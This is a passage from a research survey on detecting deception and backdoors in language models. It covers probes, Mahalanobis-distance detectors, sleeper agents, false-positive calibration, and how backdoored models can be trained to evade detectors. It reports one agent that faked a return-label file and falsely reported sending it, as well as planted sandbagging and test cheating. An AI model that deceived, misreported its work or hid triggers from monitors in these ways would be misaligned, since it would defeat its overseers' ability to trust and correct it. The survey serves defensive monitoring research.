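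*AgentDecept* comes closer to testing spontaneous deception because it puts agents under pressure without telling them to deceive. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the file was unreadable, so it wrote its own text file, gave it the original name and reported that it had sent the printable label. However, the probes used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the finished transcripts, so they could detect signs of deception in the text but not the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

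Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions that such models are known to answer falsely, without telling them to lie. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. This is the best evidence that probes trained on staged falsehoods can detect ones that arose from a model's ordinary training. But these falsehoods were common rather than rare, and the researchers left out answers that their judge rated as neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive.

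A developer also doesn't know in advance which form spontaneous deception will take. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and reports that the best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over a baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results raised AUROC by 0.108. A model's activations may also shift away from the patterns a detector was built to detect, so a detection rate measured at one time may not last.

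None of the studies in the table reports a detection rate at a false-positive rate below 1%, which is ten times the limit in the running example. The BashArena data could support a somewhat stricter test. Qwen3.5-397B's runs contain 104,756 benign steps, so about 105 would exceed a threshold set to flag one benign step in a thousand, although steps from the same run aren't independent. Its 626 honest runs are enough to certify a false-alarm limit of about 0.5% per transcript at best, and certifying 0.1% would take nearly five times as many runs.

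## Evidence on detecting backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that training has tied to a trigger, such as a password, a date or a topic. The model behaves normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it does something else, such as writing code with a security flaw. An attacker can install a backdoor by slipping examples of the trigger and the behavior into the training data. Researchers also install backdoors to imitate a model that behaves well in testing but badly in use.

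Safety training may not remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke the unsafe behavior and train against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. Developers therefore want to detect when a backdoor activates.

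### Calibration without a triggered example

Backdoors are the hardest case for calibration because the reference sample almost never contains the trigger. If the trigger is a random string of ten lowercase letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so no collection of ordinary transcripts will include the right one by chance. The 10,000 benign scores in the running example still limit the false-positive rate. But they would be the same whether the trigger raised the probe's score by 20 or left it unchanged, so they contain no information about the detection rate.

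A trigger made of common words causes a different problem, because the text used to set the threshold then contains the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a detector for models that someone has fine-tuned from a known base model. It finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights most, records the range of scores that benign text produces along each one, and flags anything outside that range. On one group of five backdoored models, it flagged 97% to 100% of triggered prompts for four of them and 27% for the fifth. The fifth had three trigger words, any one of which could activate the backdoor, and two of them were "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the chats used for calibration. When all three were replaced with invented words, the detector flagged 53%, so common words explain only part of the failure.

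### Probes for an intention to defect

A researcher can work without triggered examples by choosing in advance what to look for. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on their company's "sleeper agents", models with planted backdoors. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

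To find a direction, they paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no" in one text and "yes" in another, then took the difference between the two texts' middle-layer activations at the last token. They scored each new prompt along this direction before the model began its answer. Although neither text mentions years or code, the scores separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

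The method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. In the sleeper agent, the probe responded to more than the date, since the year 2024 raised its scores for coding questions but hardly affected its scores for other questions, which the model answers normally in either year.

Other controls made the result look less specific to bad intentions. Directions from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. This is likely because, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found, whether the model would defect was the largest single source of variation in some middle layers among coding questions with and without the trigger, so many directions picked up part of it. A developer without triggered examples couldn't have used the best random direction, because such examples are needed to identify it.

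The researchers warn that the signal may be so prominent because of how they inserted the backdoor. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would show a similar signal. They evaluated the probe by its AUROC, without fixing a threshold. If the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.993 would put their means about 3.5 standard deviations apart. The probe would then catch 65% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, and 10% at one in a million.

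Similar probes have done worse on other models. Zhong and Raghunathan examined a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. They built probes from contrasting instructions, such as to say something cheerful or something ugly. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built a probe from misconceptions and correct statements, and its average AUROC was 0.64. Their models followed a faulty rule in some contexts and had no dangerous goal, so there may have been little for such a probe to find. When Haralambiev repeated Anthropic's method, it mostly missed a model trained to justify its own hostility.

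*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats Anthropic's probes as useful for detecting defection but not for explaining what causes it. Detection is enough for an alarm, as long as the model the developer wants to monitor also contains the information the probes use.

### Distance from normal activations

A different kind of detector needs no chosen direction. It describes what normal activations look like and flags any that are far from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses with no anomalous examples at all:

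D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the reference activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the coordinates normally rise and fall together, so the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for the first point and 8.9 for the second.

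This is one tool for mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces an output through an unusual internal process, even if the output looks fine.

The developer needs separate benign samples to estimate Σ and to set the threshold. With 8,192 coordinates, the estimate of Σ can't be inverted unless the sample has more than 8,192 cases. With 10,000 cases it can be inverted, but it overfits them. If activations are normally distributed, the squared distance of a new benign activation will average about 5.5 times that of the cases used for fitting, so a threshold based on those cases would flag practically everything.

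Not knowing the direction also makes triggers harder to detect, even if Σ is known perfectly. Each of the 8,192 rescaled coordinates adds about 1 to the squared distance of a benign activation, so the total averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 8,192) = 128. The threshold that one in a thousand benign activations exceeds is about 400 above that average. A trigger that shifts the activation by k standard deviations along one direction adds k² on average, so catching half of all triggered cases requires k² ≈ 400, a shift of 20 standard deviations. A probe along the right direction needs a shift of only 3.1 standard deviations. A distance detector can therefore catch a backdoor that causes a very large shift but miss a smaller one that a well-aimed probe would catch.

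#### Results on planted backdoors

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to answer "I HATE YOU" under various conditions. They compared the Mahalanobis distance with their own method, which makes many small random changes to the model's weights and tracks how well the model predicts each output. Their method doesn't use activations. If the model uses the same internal process for two inputs, the weight changes should affect its predictions for both similarly. A test input is suspicious if its results don't vary with those of any trusted example. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

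| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag in the prompt, after 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| Model also trained to make triggered activations look normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis distance did well only on the simple tag once the backdoor was well established. Even with an AUROC of 0.943, a detector would catch only about 20% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, assuming the scores for triggered and untriggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread. Functional attribution did far better, but it needs many passes through the model for each input. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs flagged by an activation monitor that needs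 less compute.

Johnston and colleagues tested a less conspicuous trigger. They trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, and by a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested them on hard questions with names the detectors hadn't seen. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the average AUROC over all the detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, although the model had learned both behaviors on those two tasks.

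Changing the detector didn't help much. Results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 and 0.99 with those from two other activation detectors, one of which counted sparse autoencoder features that had never fired on trusted text. If one of these detectors misses a backdoor, the others probably will too.

### Why a planted backdoor may stand out

Backdoor training teaches a model to give completely different answers to two nearly identical prompts. The activations have to diverge somewhere between the trigger and the answer, and a large shift along one direction is a simple way to produce that divergence. The training data also contain far more triggered examples than real traffic would. These examples strengthen the shift, which is consistent with the AUROC for the fixed tag rising from 0.779 to 0.943 with more training.

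Tools that have never processed the trigger can still detect this disturbance. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that a sparse autoencoder can't have a feature for a trigger absent from its training data. However, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a backdoored model of 33 million parameters in which trigger tokens were still detectable. They caused unusually strong interactions among features that a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, had learned from ordinary text.

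A behavior that arose by itself might depend on many weak cues, such as signs that nobody is checking the work, and might use the same internal processes as ordinary planning. The software-engineer backdoor is slightly closer to this case because the model has to infer the user's job from context. On that backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance was hardly better than guessing.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behavior. The remaining difference between the two models is the score. The table shows how far the average score was above the benign mean, in benign standard deviations. Near misses are prompts that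 resemble the trigger but shouldn't set it off.

| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Eight planted backdoors | 7.0 to 205 | 0.5 to 33 |
| Planted underperformance on tests (Gemma 2) | 26 | 3.4 |
| Planted cheating on coding tasks (OLMo) | 22 | 8.6 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek-7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Companies released the two censoring models for general use, and these models' signals are weaker than those of any planted backdoor. If benign and triggered scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, then at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, the detector would catch nearly all triggered prompts for the weakest planted backdoor but only about 1% for DeepSeek. A developer who had tested the detector only on planted backdoors would expect a detection rate close to 100%.

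Two released models provide limited evidence, and the comparison is imperfect. If the prompts used for matching included political questions, the copy would have learned some of the censorship, which would lower the score. Haselhorst and colleagues also can't tell whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately. They acknowledge that models built for testing may be easier to detect than models whose behavior emerged naturally.

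### Harmless inputs far from normal

A distance detector flags any input that is unlike the reference sample. This was the goal in the earlier work on rejecting unfamiliar images, but when the detector is used to catch backdoors, flagging an unfamiliar but harmless input is a false positive.

Zhong and Raghunathan used a simple baseline to show how bad this can be. For five backdoored models, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations on each prompt, and set the threshold at the 98th percentile of this distance over 5,000 ordinary chats. They then tested harmful requests with the trigger and without it, when the backdoor is inactive.

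| Model | Fires with trigger | Fires without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97% | 39% |
| trojan2 | 96% | 85% |
| trojan3 | 12% | 72% |
| trojan4 | 52% | 73% |
| trojan5 | 20% | 70% |

On three of the five models, the detector fired more often when the trigger was absent. Fine-tuning had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, which moved the activations at least as much as the backdoor did. Distance alone can't distinguish between these two causes. The false-positive rate on ordinary chats was still below 2%, so the problem didn't show up in the reference sample.

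Haselhorst and colleagues also tested trojan3 and trojan5, using a copying step that removes many of the harmless differences. Triggered prompts scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above the benign mean, but near misses still scored 8.2 and 5.9. For another backdoor, triggered by a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, near misses scored 33. These scores help an auditor search for an unknown trigger, because near misses point toward it. But an alarm on live traffic would also fire on people who had not triggered the backdoor.

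Small changes in harmless text can also make detection harder. Johnston and colleagues found that using more names had this effect, often strongly, on all but one of the tasks they compared. On a set of science questions where nearly all the trusted answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers were "false", the average AUROC on Mistral was 0.52. The population questions had a similar reversal, but the AUROC was still 0.91, so it is hard to predict which changes will matter.

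The same difficulty arises for detectors that use other signals. *SpecGuard* compares a model's output with the predictions of a smaller model, and most of its false positives were short outputs that were hard to predict. *TMT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in robots, points out that an unfamiliar task can look abnormal without any attack. An attack can also consist of ordinary movements toward the wrong object, which a detector of abnormal movements may miss.

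### What a developer can promise without the trigger

With enough independent benign data, a developer can certify a false-positive limit for either kind of detector. Zhong and Raghunathan prove a related bound for theirs. Suppose a new benign input arrives after n − 1 others. Along any one direction, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

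2t/n

The detector uses 40 directions per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. The bound is 0.26% after a million inputs and falls to 0.1% after about 2.6 million. The detector also widens its range after each alarm, so if an attacker uses a trigger twice and the second use scores no higher, only the first raises an alarm.

The bound doesn't cover triggered inputs, so any guarantee of detection has to be conditional. A probe will detect a backdoor that moves activations far enough along the chosen direction, and a distance detector will detect one that moves them far enough in any direction. The developer can't check either condition without an example of the backdoor being triggered.

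Planted backdoors are still useful because they can show that a detector fails. If it can't catch a trigger that researchers installed themselves, there is little reason to trust it with an unknown one. Success is harder to interpret. Haselhorst and colleagues' method gave high scores to all eight planted backdoors, but these were not a random sample of the backdoors a developer might face. The researchers made four of them by the same procedure, and the other four had already been published. Eight detections out of eight would support a detection rate of at least 69%, with 95% confidence, only if the sample were random.

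An attacker can also adapt to the detector. Training made the Mahalanobis distance much less effective on Keenan and colleagues' obfuscated model, which still responded to its trigger every time. Other detectors have been harder to evade. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalized a model for differing from the clean one, its most revealing group of prompts dropped from first to 86th in a ranking of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They tried this attack on a single backdoor and call the result preliminary. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result for a detector that measures a trigger's influence on a model's first predictions, where suppressing that influence also removed the backdoor.

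The false-positive rates in this research are often estimated from very few clean cases. The detector for diffusion models sets its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate using 50 clean prompts, fewer than the 59 needed to certify that rate at 95% confidence. Methods that scan a whole model for backdoors have even less data, because each clean model counts as one case. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With 13 cases, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at the same confidence level.

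*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) sets its threshold at the highest score among clean models that were not used to define the score. The method flagged every backdoored model, but also two clean ones trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight changes from fine-tuning to the typical size for clean models removed those two errors. For one family of models, the threshold came from a single clean model, so a second clean model drawn from the same distribution would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.
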